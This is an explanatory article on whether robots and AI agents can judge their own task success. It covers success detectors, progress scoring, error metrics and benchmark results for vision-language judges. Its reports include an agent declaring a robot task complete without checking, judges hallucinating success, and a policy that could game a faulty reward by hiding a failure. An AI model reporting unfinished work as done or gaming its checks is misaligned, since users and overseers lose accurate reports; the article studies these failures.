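# Can a robot or AI agent judge whether its own task was done well?

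## What does it mean for a machine to judge its own work?

Robots and software agents that take instructions in plain language have to judge for themselves when they have finished. On an assembly line, an engineer can fit a switch that trips when the part is in place. A general-purpose household robot gets too many different instructions for engineers to fit a switch for each one, so it has to judge the result itself, usually through its cameras. A web agent, a program that operates websites on a user's behalf, does the same with screenshots or the text of a page. *Self-verification* means checking a task with the same model that did it, or with signals from inside that model. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google DeepMind's announcement of a model that plans and supervises a robot's work, Hansen and Xu (2026) count knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in robotics.

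A household robot has been told to put a mug in a drawer and close it. It has lowered the mug, opened its gripper and pushed the drawer back towards the cabinet. Now it must decide whether to stop, try again or report to its owner. Its camera shows the drawer front and no mug, which is how the scene would look whether the mug was in the drawer or had rolled behind the cabinet. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) includes hidden objects, poor lighting and ambiguous instructions among the things that make it hard to judge whether a task has succeeded.

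The *actor* is the robot or agent that carries out the task. A robot acts through a *policy*, a learned program that turns observations into movements. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe household manipulation, writes a policy as π : O × L → Δ(A). The policy takes an observation from O (camera images, joint positions) and an instruction from L, and returns a probability distribution over possible actions. The record of observations and actions in each attempt is called a *trajectory*. In a simulator, the trajectory can also include the true state of the world at every step, such as the exact position of a mug. A real robot has only pictures of that state, which causes much of the difficulty of self-checking.

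The *verifier* is whatever evaluates the actor's work: a person, a written rule, a separate model, or the actor itself. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. The context contains the observations and the goal. The candidate can be a short burst of movement, a finished attempt or an entire policy, and the score can be a yes or no, a number or a distribution. The simplest verifier is a *success detector*, which gives a yes or no answer to whether an attempt succeeded.

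Many success detectors are *vision-language models*, which take images and text and answer in text. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained one by using a fixed template to turn each task into a question. For the mug, the model would get a short clip and the question "Did the robot successfully put the mug in the drawer?"

### Two ways to be wrong

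A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it judges a failed attempt a success, and a *false rejection* when it judges a successful attempt a failure. In a made-up example, suppose the robot tries the mug task 100 times and a verifier judges every attempt.

| What happened | Verdict "done" | Verdict "not done" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in drawer, drawer closed | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Task failed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
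| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The false rejection rate is the share of successes rejected, 9 out of 90, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of failures accepted, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 81 + 4 out of 100, or 85%.

A recording that answers "done" every time would get all 90 successes right and all 10 failures wrong. Its plain accuracy would be 90%, five points higher than the verifier's, even though the verifier caught four real failures. *Balanced accuracy* removes the advantage of always guessing the common answer by averaging the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. The verifier scores (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65 and the recording scores (1.00 + 0) / 2 = 0.50. Random guessing also averages 0.50, however the attempts split between successes and failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026),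 a test of vision-language models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts, reports balanced accuracy for this reason, as Du and colleagues did earlier.

The gap between plain and balanced accuracy also appears in published results. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), coding agents controlled simulated robot arms and decided for themselves when to declare a task complete. One agent, Claude Code, claimed completion in nearly every episode, so its published rates work out to about 75% plain accuracy but about 59% balanced accuracy.

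Balanced accuracy weights both types of error equally, even if one is more serious. It also leaves out how often the robot fails, which its owner needs to know before trusting a "done" verdict. In the table, 6 of the 87 accepted attempts are failures, about 7%. If the same verifier judged a robot that succeeds half the time, it would accept 45 of 50 successes and 30 of 50 failures. Its error rates and balanced accuracy would be unchanged, but 40% of its "done" verdicts would be false. Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics for testing verifiers, one of which reports the two error types separately, so a reader can redo this calculation for a different robot.

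### Where a verdict comes from

The most direct source of judgment is a person. The owner can open the drawer and look. If a web agent was told to order a phone charger, someone can read the log of its clicks and pages. Six experts did this kind of work for *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a test set for automatic judges of web agents. A person can judge almost any task and has some idea what the instruction was for. People sometimes disagree, and Du and colleagues settled conflicts between their raters by majority vote. The larger problem is the amount of work. Navasardyan and colleagues point to RoboArena, a comparison of seven robot policies that took 600 double-blind episodes across seven institutions.

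A written rule replaces the person with a test fixed in advance. For the mug, it might require that the mug's centre lie inside the drawer and that the drawer be less than a centimetre open. Such a rule takes almost no effort to check in a simulator, because the physics engine gives the exact position of every object. In a kitchen, the robot has only an estimate of where the mug is, which is why Wan and colleagues describe such rules as confined to simulation. Rules are easier to apply to software agents. In a test shop, for example, a script can check the database for exactly one order with the right product number, without estimating anything.

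A separate model can also do the judging. Given the recording and the instruction, a vision-language model answers whether the mug is in the drawer. It doesn't need access to the robot's inner workings, so in principle one judge can serve many robots. A language model can judge web agents in the same way, but only from what its operators show it. The judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) were given a page's text structure, cut to 12,000 characters, and no screenshots.

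The judgments that need the least computation use internal signals that the machine's policy already produces as it acts. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two such signals. One measures how far the policy's internal activations lie from their usual range, and the other measures whether successive planned movements agree. The combination adds so little computation that it can run while the robot is moving, and it worked both in simulation and on real kitchen tasks. For a language model, a rough equivalent would be the probability it assigned to the words "task complete" as it wrote them.

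Wan and colleagues point out that such signals measure whether a behaviour looks familiar or reliable to the policy, so a familiar-looking failure can score well. A robot that has put away a hundred mugs may move just as smoothly when one tips over the back edge of the drawer.

Self-verification also includes a common in-between case, in which the model that planned the movements looks at the final image and decides whether the task is complete. It answers a question about a picture, as a separate judge would, but it carries over any assumptions it made while acting.

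Wan and colleagues compare all these sources on two properties. *Availability* covers the resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often one can ask for it. *Credibility* is how much one can learn about the task from a high score. Across the roughly 150 systems they surveyed, credibility falls as availability rises. For example, having a person open the drawer is a slow but believable check, while an internal signal arrives many times a second but is weak evidence about the mug.

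In the literature, checks that are easier to run tend to be less trustworthy, though nobody has measured this on a common scale. Rules in a simulator can be both easy to run and trustworthy, but they depend on exact knowledge of the scene, which isn't available in a real kitchen. The trade-off also seems less severe for software, wherever a script can read the relevant state directly.

### What "done" can mean

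A correct "yes" from a verifier can mean different things. The narrowest meaning is that the goal state holds, for example that the mug is in the drawer and the drawer is shut. Most success detectors and simulator rules check only this.

A robot can reach that state without doing the task *well*. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks how robots carry out kitchen tasks, using rules that cover the whole run. One rule, □(ReachIn → FixOpen), where □ means "at every step", requires a drawer or cabinet to be fully open whenever the robot reaches into it. A robot that forces its hand into a half-open drawer breaks this rule even if it then sets the mug down perfectly, and a photograph of the closed drawer afterwards will show nothing wrong. Smooth movement isn't enough either, because the robot may still put the mug in the wrong place.

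A robot can complete its task and still cause harm along the way, such as knocking over a glass while reaching for the drawer. Peng and colleagues therefore score task completion and safety as two separate yes-or-no outcomes. Across more than 23,000 runs, 6 to 21% of the successful ones, depending on the policy, broke a safety rule by spilling, tipping, colliding or doing things in the wrong order. The tasks were built around such hazards, so the share for ordinary chores could well be lower. Software agents can also cause side effects, for example by buying several irrelevant products when the user asked for one. Experts in *AgentRewardBench* flag this as a side effect whether or not the agent also bought the requested item. *To Jev or Not to Jev* suggests that automatic judges find side effects much harder to spot than pointless repetition, though its comparison included only 19 trajectories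 with side effects.

The broadest claim is that the user got what they wanted. A written rule can reject work that meets this standard or accept work that doesn't. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated button-pressing task whose success rule requires exactly two presses of a blue button between two groups of red presses, though the instruction never mentions this. In another benchmark, a task to shake a bottle counts as done once the robot has lifted it.

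Huang and colleagues tested how much such mismatches matter by comparing two versions of a self-improving robot agent on 16 tasks with faulty rules. The learning part of one version could read the rules, while that of the other learned only whether each attempt had passed. Under the original rules, the version with access succeeded in 51.6% of test episodes and the other in 27.8%. The team then rewrote the rules to require only what the instructions said and judged the same episodes again. This time the version with access scored 45.0% and the other 47.2%. Since the robots' behaviour was the same in both counts, the original lead came from requirements that the instructions left out. The rewritten rules are still one team's reading of the instructions, and the paper treats them as a proxy.

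An instruction only approximates what someone wants. An owner who asks a robot to put a mug in the drawer probably assumes the robot will notice that the mug is half full of coffee.

### What happens to the verdict

A robot first uses a verdict to decide whether to retry a failed attempt or move on to the next part of its plan, and Graesser and Xu describe success detection as the step that makes this choice possible. After a false acceptance, the robot can move on to the next chore with a mug still on the floor, while a false rejection can make it return to a drawer that was already fine and risk breaking something.

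A machine's verdict on its work is also a report to the user, who may have no other information. In one real-robot trial by Bai and colleagues, a program written by Claude Code set down three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, then reported that the task was complete, which a user in another room would have believed.

Developers also use verdicts to score systems, by running a policy many times and publishing the share of "done" answers as its success rate. The invented verifier from the table would report 87% for the good robot, close to the true 90%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. For the clumsy robot it would report 75% when the truth is 50%. It still ranks the two correctly, but it shows a gap of 12 points when the real gap is 40. Wan and colleagues argue that errors average out when a verifier only ranks or filters attempts made without access to its score.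 That seems right for random errors, but a consistent bias towards "done" remains however many attempts the developers run.

Finally, verdicts are used to train the next version of the system, either to select which attempts go into its training data or as the reward it learns to maximise. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of computer-using agents and robots, warns that wrong judgements can let failed behaviour into the training data. Using verdicts as rewards carries a further risk because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including attempts that the verifier wrongly accepts. If the verifier accepts any attempt that ends with the drawer shut and no mug in view, a policy can get the full reward by dropping the mug behind the cabinet and closing the drawer.

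## How does a household robot check its work from camera images?

Two papers describe a camera check in enough detail to follow step by step with the mug. *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that practises tasks and collects training data without a person present. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that writes out its movements as text, with a separate model checking each step. Both teams tested on a single arm in a lab, but the procedure would be much the same in a kitchen.

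### From instruction to verdict

RADAR takes one image of the workspace after the arm has finished. Hancock and colleagues use two, one from just before a movement and one from just after. In the mug example, the earlier image would show the mug on the counter. With only the later image, a verifier can tell that no mug is in view, but not whether there was one to put away.

Next, a language model rewrites the instruction as a question. Wang and colleagues added this step because vision-language models often struggle to evaluate a command directly. They give the language model a few examples, one of which turns an order to move a red object from a cloth to a table into "Is the red object on the cloth or the table?" The mug instruction might become "Is the mug in the drawer, and is the drawer closed?" The vision-language model never gets the original instruction, so if the question leaves out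 the drawer being closed, the model may not mention it.

The robot then sends the image and the question to the vision-language model, which replies in ordinary sentences. A reply such as "The drawer is closed and the counter is clear" is hard for a control program to use, so another language model reduces it to True or False. This last model gets the instruction as well as the question and the reply. It needs all three, because "the table" is a correct answer to the red-object question but only means success if the table was where the object was supposed to go. The three stages are:

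q = M_translate(c)

r = M_vision(s, q)

b = M_parse(c, q, r)

Here c is the command, q the question, s the final image, r the reply and b the verdict. Only M_vision receives the image, so if it replies that the mug is in the drawer, M_parse returns True even if the mug is somewhere else.

Wang and colleagues present the three stages as a fix for false acceptances in SOAR, an earlier system that relied on a single query. Separating the stages should prevent errors from misreading a wordy reply, but it can't correct a reply that is wrong. The paper doesn't report the checker's accuracy. Its simulated trials measure how often the arm completed its tasks, and its trials on a real arm are demonstrations.

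The verdict determines what the robot does next. RADAR plans each task together with its reverse, so that the arm can restore the scene and practise again. The reverse of the mug task would be to open the drawer, take the mug out and put it back on the counter. If the verdict on the forward task is True, the arm keeps the recording and starts the reverse. If that passes too, it keeps both recordings and repeats the task. If only the reverse fails, it keeps the forward recording and plans a new task from the current scene. If the forward task fails, it discards the recording and replans. A household robot has no reason to take the mug out again, but it also has to use the verdict to choose whether to stop, retry or make a new plan.

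### Checking before the drawer closes

With the mug, a single check at the end comes too late, because the closed drawer hides it. Hancock and colleagues have the robot check after every step. Their model first lists the steps it expects to need, which might be moving to the mug, grasping it, lifting it, carrying it to the open drawer, releasing it and closing the drawer. After each movement, a verifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets the images from before and after, along with written descriptions of the current and next steps. It returns a success value, a confidence level and a reason. The robot then either repeats the step or goes on to the next one.

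Given the next step, the verifier can judge how precise the current one has to be. The team's prompt counts a movement towards an object as successful only if the gripper ends up where the next grasp would work. A gripper that stops two centimetres to the side of the mug's handle has moved to the mug, but it fails this test. Similarly, releasing the mug should count as a failure if its handle sticks up above the edge of the drawer, because the next step is to close the drawer.

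While the drawer is still open, a camera above it can show the mug inside. If the robot records that result, it only has to check at the end that the drawer closed. The mug could still tip over as the drawer closes, but that is a much smaller uncertainty than not knowing whether it went in at all.

The list of steps stays fixed throughout an attempt. The verifier can make the robot repeat a step, but it can't add a missing one. If the plan doesn't include opening the drawer, the robot could keep trying to put the mug into a closed drawer.

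Hancock and colleagues also wanted the acting model to do this check itself. They prepared pairs of images with a step description, and labelled a pair as a success only when the second image was taken directly after that step. Their model couldn't judge the pairs reliably, so they used Gemini instead. That result comes from one 12-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about what larger models could do. Gemini wasn't fully independent of the robot's training, since the team had used it to divide the training recordings into steps and describe them.

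### Clips, progress scores and goal pictures

Du and colleagues introduced the approach of asking a model a yes-or-no question about a robot's video, which they called SuccessVQA. They cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds and kept one frame per second, so the model received eight images at a time. They then fine-tuned the existing model (trained it further) on clips that people had labelled.

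They used two rules to judge a whole attempt from the model's answers about individual clips. For a robot arm inserting gears, an attempt counted as a success only if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. Requiring the "no" prevents the robot from getting credit for a gear that was already in place. For a simulated household, where some instructions asked for an action rather than a final state, a "yes" for any clip was enough. That rule makes sense for hitting a candle with a pillow, but it would be a mistake for putting the mug in the drawer, since the robot could put the mug in and then knock it out again.

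A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how far the robot got. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a model estimates a completion percentage for every frame. GVL treats progress in an expert demonstration as the share of the recording that has gone by, so frame t out of T has the value t/T, from 0 at the start to 1 when the task is finished.

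When Ma and colleagues gave the model frames in their normal order, its percentages for task progress rose steadily whatever the robot did. A robot that dropped a mug halfway through would have received much the same scores as one that put it away. They suggest that the order provides a shortcut, because models learn from videos that run forwards. They therefore shuffle the frames, so that the model has to look for evidence of progress in each image. They leave the first frame in place as a reference point, because many tasks would look just as plausible in reverse. Without it, a robot putting a mug away could appear to be taking it out. *ROVER* (2025), a later study of video reasoning, reproduces the prompt. It also describes the robot's skill level as unknown and includes an instruction to give a negative percentage if the scene is further from the goal than when the robot started.

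GVL can also detect success. The software ranks the frames by their estimated percentages and compares this ranking with the order in which the camera recorded them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ma and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.5 in their success-detection test. The test assumes that a successful attempt progresses fairly steadily, while a failed one contains repeated movements that are hard to put in order. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the percentages, so scores that climb from 0 to 10% can get the same correlation as scores that climb to 100%. A robot that makes smooth progress but stops early could therefore still pass.

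Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that openly available models understand robot videos better than the percentages they write would suggest. Their method doesn't have the model write a number. It gives the model the video so far and a statement that the robot completes the task, then measures the probability of "True" as the next word:

r(t) = log p(True | video up to t, instruction)

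The probability comes from the judging model, not from the internal signals of the robot's policy. Repeating the calculation at evenly spaced points in the video produces a progress curve. To make the curves easier to read, Chen and colleagues rescale each one so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This removes the original values of those scores, as two invented attempts at the mug task show.

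| Video so far | First attempt: probability of "True" | First attempt: rescaled | Second attempt: probability of "True" | Second attempt: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 2% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Up to the middle | 10% | 0.47 | 0.5% | 0.47 |
| Whole recording | 60% | 1 | 3% | 1 |

The rescaled curves are identical, even though the model gives the second attempt only a 3% probability of being complete. Chen and colleagues therefore use rescaled scores to follow progress within a recording and scores based on the original probabilities to compare attempts.

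Even the original probabilities don't provide an obvious threshold for success. Over 150 successful recordings, the average log score was −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the right instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. The model clearly separated right from wrong instructions, but a robot that required a probability above 50% would probably reject many successful attempts. For success detection, the team combined two measurements. One is how much "True" rises relative to "False" between the start and the end of the recording, an idea similar to Du and colleagues' comparison of the first and last clips. The other is the answer to a direct yes-or-no question about the full video.

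The wording of the prompt affects these scores. Chen and colleagues also tried measuring the probability of the instruction's own words, which worked less well. They think this is because an object in the video makes its name more likely, whether or not the robot has done anything with it. For example, a visible apple raises the probability of "apple" in "peel the apple". Putting the prompt into a chat format could also reduce performance substantially. A developer who changes the prompt or the model therefore has to test the checker again, even if the camera and the robot stay the same.

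A picture of the finished scene can replace the written instruction. Ma and colleagues used the last frame as the goal for recordings that had no task description. They compared GVL with LIV, an older model that turns images into lists of numbers and measures how close the current image is to the goal. Goal pictures are convenient for things that are tedious to describe, such as how someone likes a table set. They are less useful for the mug, which is out of sight once the task is finished. The owner would have to photograph the mug in the open drawer, and the robot would have to compare the images before closing the drawer. A simple similarity score can also change when the sun goes down or someone moves a plate.

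### What the picture leaves out

A better prompt can't recover something the camera didn't record, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The robot can check an earlier image or open the drawer again, but reopening it takes longer and gives the robot another chance to knock something over.

Contact is harder to see than position. From the side, a gripper with its fingers around a mug's handle can look almost the same as one with its fingers just behind the handle. If the robot lifts its arm and the next image shows that the mug has risen too, the robot has hold of it. Force sensors in the gripper could detect this sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest touch sensing as one way to make their robot's resets more reliable.

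An ordinary colour image doesn't measure weight or temperature. An opaque mug looks the same from the side whether it is empty or full of coffee, although the load on the robot's joints would differ when the robot lifts it. A hob that has just been switched off can look like a cold one. Steam or a glowing ring would suggest heat, but a hob with neither may still be too hot to touch.

A camera can pick up a coffee stain on white china, but it may miss a film of grease and can't show whether bacteria are present. Progress scores also don't suit cleaning well. Ma and colleagues warn that wiping and stirring may be hard to judge because video frames of these tasks have no single natural order. For example, a cloth's fifth pass over a counter looks much like its first.

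Small distances can also be lost in a camera image. Suppose a camera one metre from a drawer takes an image 640 pixels wide, covering 1.5 metres of kitchen. From directly above, a one-centimetre gap between the drawer and the cabinet is about four pixels wide. If the software shrinks the image to 224 pixels wide for the model, the gap shrinks to about one and a half pixels. From straight in front, the camera can't see the gap. The drawer front is one centimetre closer to the camera, so it looks about 1% larger, which adds less than two pixels to a front 40 centimetres wide. A cheap switch inside the cabinet would detect more reliably whether the drawer is closed.

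A camera image also shows only part of the room. If the robot's elbow knocks a glass off the counter behind the camera, an image of the drawer will still support a correct "yes" to the question about the mug. The owner would need a different question and a different view to find out about the glass.

### Which view, and which moments?

Ma and colleagues found that a view from above had too little detail to distinguish the stages of opening a drawer, one of their seven real-robot tasks. The average correlation between estimated and actual frame order was only 0.09. When they used the estimates to decide which movements a policy should learn from most, the policy opened the drawer in 4 out of 10 trials, compared with 6 out of 10 without the estimates. Ten trials are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the same thing happened in a gear-removal task with the same kind of view. They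 also found that in many low-scoring recordings in DROID, a large collection of household robot data, the camera angle missed the robot's motion or the arm blocked the view.

A detector can also fail when the camera shows the evidence from an unfamiliar angle. Du and colleagues trained detectors on images from a camera in front of a basket of gears, then tested them on images from a camera behind it. In judging whether the medium gear had been inserted, the balanced accuracy of a detector built specially for the task fell from 98.4% to 53.1%, almost to chance. Their fine-tuned vision-language model fell only from 94.4% to 89.8%. They attribute its smaller drop to the wider range of images in its original training. This matters for a household robot with a camera on its head or wrist, because the camera will rarely view a drawer from the same position twice.

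Extra cameras can cover some blind spots. A wrist camera could see into the drawer while the arm blocks the head camera's view. The model then has to identify the mug in both images as the same one and account for the possibility that one image is out of date. Ma and colleagues tried several viewpoints individually but had not tested whether combining them improved the estimates.

The robot can also miss events that happen between images. At one frame per second, an event that lasts 0.3 seconds has about a 30% chance of appearing in a frame. A mug could bounce off the edge of the drawer between two images, though its final position might still reveal the failure. GVL takes 30 frames from every recording, regardless of length, so frames from a two-minute chore are about four seconds apart. RADAR uses a single final image, which can't show a spill that the robot has since covered with a plate.

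Sending more frames to the model reduces these gaps but takes more computation. Du and colleagues warned in 2023 that running a large vision-language model took enough computation to make it difficult to detect success during a task. Even a correct final frame shows only the moment it was taken. The people who labelled the team's gear recordings withdrew the success label if the gear came out again. A household drawer can also roll back open after the robot turns away.

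### What robot developers offered in 2026

Developers can use Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models for these checks. ER stands for embodied reasoning, the company's term for reasoning about the physical world. When Google DeepMind (2026) released version 1.6 in April, it listed success detection, planning and spatial understanding among the model's specialities. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain*, the company reported that version 1.6 recognised completed tasks better than both its predecessor and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model.

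Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, followed in July. Hansen and Xu report that it now detects success and failure from raw video instead of still snapshots, so it can catch failures such as spills while the robot is still working, which a check of only the finished scene can't do. ENTER.CO's *Google presenta Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives the example of confirming that a light bulb is properly in place before starting the next step.

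The model also rates a task's progress on a five-level scale. Infobae's *Google crea un cerebro para que robots entiendan el mundo* (2026) reports that the model chose the right level 57% of the time in tests, and found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91% accuracy. The 91% figure covers only the timing of events, which is a different problem from judging whether a chore is finished, such as whether a mug is behind a closed drawer front.

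ER 2 relies on other models to produce the movements (ENTER.CO), so when it judges a step, it is checking its own plan but another model's movements. Google DeepMind develops those action models separately. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new one in November, with the stated aims of improving dexterity, reliability and safety. Better movements may leave ER 2 fewer failures to catch, but they don't make its judgments more accurate.

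Developers can use ER 2 through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, so outsiders can test its success detection on their own recordings, though the published scores are Google's own. Google also showed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fetching an object after a plain-language request. This demonstration shows that the system can complete the task under those conditions, but not how often it fails or wrongly reports that it has finished. The Decoder reports a more practical use, in which Spot reads instruments during inspections, but reading a pressure gauge is a different task from judging a household chore.

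People still judge many of the attempts that robots learn from. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot policies, improved its π*₀.₆ model through practice on real robots, but Chen and colleagues point out that people labelled the outcomes. The company's training results therefore aren't evidence that the finished robot can check its work automatically, though they don't rule it out.

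People also supervise some robots while they work. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius, a research system in which an operator takes over a robot arm at difficult moments and the robot later learns from the corrections. Sirius-Fleet extends this to a group of robots and uses models that predict failures from images to decide when a person should step in. Its developers relax the thresholds for requesting help as the policies improve. According to ENTER.CO, Google reports that ER 2 also performs better than version 1.6 when operating with human intervention.

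## How often are a robot's visual judgements of success right?

The best vision-language model in FailBench judged whether robot attempts succeeded with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four, while guessing would score 0.50. Navasardyan and colleagues built the test because developers usually measure a checker on recordings from a single project, often the one that supplied its training data. A good score on those recordings doesn't show how well the checker would work with another robot in another room.

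The team looked at about 30 public collections of robot recordings and kept 14: 12 from real robots and two from simulators. Each collection had to include its own record of which attempts succeeded. The team drew 2,197 attempts from them, including 1,176 failures, then inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, while a policy or a human operator was attempting the task. In most of the others, someone made the mistake on purpose or created a failure afterwards by altering a successful recording.

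Each of the 13 detectors received the instruction and either the video or a set of still frames. Six were general-purpose models, two were trained for robot work in general, and five were trained specifically to judge robot attempts.

| Detector | Type | Mean balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on assembly | Failed kitchen chores caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 | 12 |
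| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 | 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.49 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.53 | 10 |
| Guardian | Judging attempts | 0.63 | 0.53 | 9 |
| RoboReward-8B | Judging attempts | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 | 6 |
| ViFailback-8B | Judging attempts | 0.59 | 0.50 | 20 |
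| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.51 | 7 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Judging attempts | 0.51 | 0.50 | 30 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Judging attempts | 0.50 | 0.49 | 22 |

The mean excludes the kitchen chores because that collection contains no successes, so its balanced accuracy can't be calculated. RoboFAC-7B correctly labelled all 30 failures there, but only because it labels almost everything a failure. In another collection, it labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures.

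A single model's score varies widely between collections. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on recordings in which human operators made mistakes on purpose, but 0.60 on assembly. On the kitchen chores, the closest match to the mug task, it judged 18 of the 30 failures to be successes. In a separate run on the same recordings it made this error 13 times, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both rates are high for a robot that is supposed to report its own failures.

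### Seeing contact

The assembly recordings show a person operating a robot arm to align, push and twist small parts on a standard task board. No detector scored above 0.60 on them in the main test, although Gemma reached 0.61 in a separate run. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the detectors may need knowledge of the board to judge these attempts, or that the parts and movements may be too small.

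The team also read through a sample of the detectors' mistakes. The detectors mostly noticed when a robot had picked up the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly missed grippers that had closed on nothing, grasps that had slipped and objects released in the wrong place. The team attributes this to the difference between seeing which object moved and seeing whether two things touched, but it did not label the recordings by type of failure and says that this interpretation has no statistical support.

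In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) had simulated robot arms pick a named object out of clutter, then sorted 611 recordings by hand into success and four kinds of failure. They gave vision-language models a picture with the target marked, followed by eight frames from the attempt, and asked which of the five outcomes had occurred. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest average accuracy, at 51.6%. The highest accuracy on any single policy's recordings was 63.1%, by Gemini 3.1.

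Those percentages aren't comparable with FailBench's, because the models had five possible answers. A program that always chose the most common outcome would be right 29% of the time. But Guru and colleagues also published how often two of the models gave each answer, so we can count how often each of those two classified an attempt as a success.

| What happened | Attempts | Gemini 3.1 answered "success" | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 answered "success" |
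|---|---|---|---|
| Robot picked up the right object | 92 | 77 | 12 |
| Robot reached the right object but failed to grasp it | 159 | 74 | 8 |
| Robot went for the right object but hit others | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Robot went for the wrong object | 157 | 10 | 1 |
| Robot touched no object | 177 | 22 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 accepted 47% of the failed grasps but only 6% of the attempts on a wrong object, which fits the distinction between contact and movement. Part of the difference may be due to the prompt, which described a successful grasp as the gripper closing around the object, whereas the people who labelled the recordings required the robot to pick the object up.

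Gemini 3.1 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 have almost the same accuracy across five outcomes, but Gemini 3.1 is much better at telling success from failure. If all four kinds of failure count as "no", its balanced accuracy is about 0.81, compared with about 0.56 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The robotics model almost never accepted a failure, but it rejected 80 of the 92 successes, usually by calling them failed grasps. A household robot that relied on it would often repeat tasks it had already finished, such as putting a mug in a drawer. Both models might answer differently if the prompt asked only for a yes or no.

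Even 0.81 isn't enough when most attempts fail. Gemini 3.1 called 193 attempts successful, and 116 of them, or 60%, were failures.

### Leaning towards "success"

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for where a verdict went wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues mostly read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest model they tested whose reasoning is available. The reasoning often mentioned the detail that would decide the verdict but left it unresolved, and Gemma answered "success" anyway. In one recording, a robot had left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning mentioned that the toy might be in the drawer or just at it, but never settled which.

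Gemma also described things that weren't in the images. In one kitchen chore, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In another case, three cameras photographed a gripper near some grapes. From one side the grapes seemed to be between its jaws, but the other two views showed them still on the table. Gemma had all three views and still rated the attempt as a success, so an extra camera doesn't help if the model fails to compare the images.

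*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which scored attempts from 1 to 5. A robot told to pull out a drawer missed the handle and slumped to one side. The drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the attempt 5. When asked to describe the video, the model wrote that the gripper's fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had then pulled. It also underrated an attempt that did open the drawer, giving it 2.

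Some models clearly lean towards judging "success", but not all do. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 leaned strongly towards "failure" in the clutter test, as did RoboFAC-7B in FailBench. A developer therefore has to measure false acceptances and false rejections for the particular model and prompt.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to correct these errors. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before a wrong verdict and 1,464 before a right one. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm, since an unclear recording could lead to both a longer text and a wrong answer. Guru and colleagues tested the effect more directly by changing how much Gemini 3.1 could reason before answering. Its accuracy was 51.2% at the lowest setting, 47.1% at the middle one and 47.9% at the highest. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 scored about the same at its low and high settings.

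Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVista*, found something similar with multiple-choice questions about robot scenes. Telling models to think step by step lowered the accuracy of all 11 models on questions about what was in the picture. The loss ranged from 11.9 percentage points for a small Qwen model to 0.3 points, or about one question, for GPT-5. The same instruction improved several models' results on planning questions. The models weren't judging finished tasks, but the results suggest why more reasoning may not help a success detector. If a model misreads the position of a gripper, its reasoning builds on that error.

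### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If detectors fail on different recordings, combining them should help. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap between two detectors' errors as the number of recordings that both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong:

overlap = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

E₁ and E₂ are the sets of recordings that each detector in a pair misjudged. An overlap of 1 means they misjudged the same recordings, and 0 means they had no errors in common. The overlap averaged 0.28 across all 78 pairs, which the team takes as a sign that the models differ in what they know or perceive.

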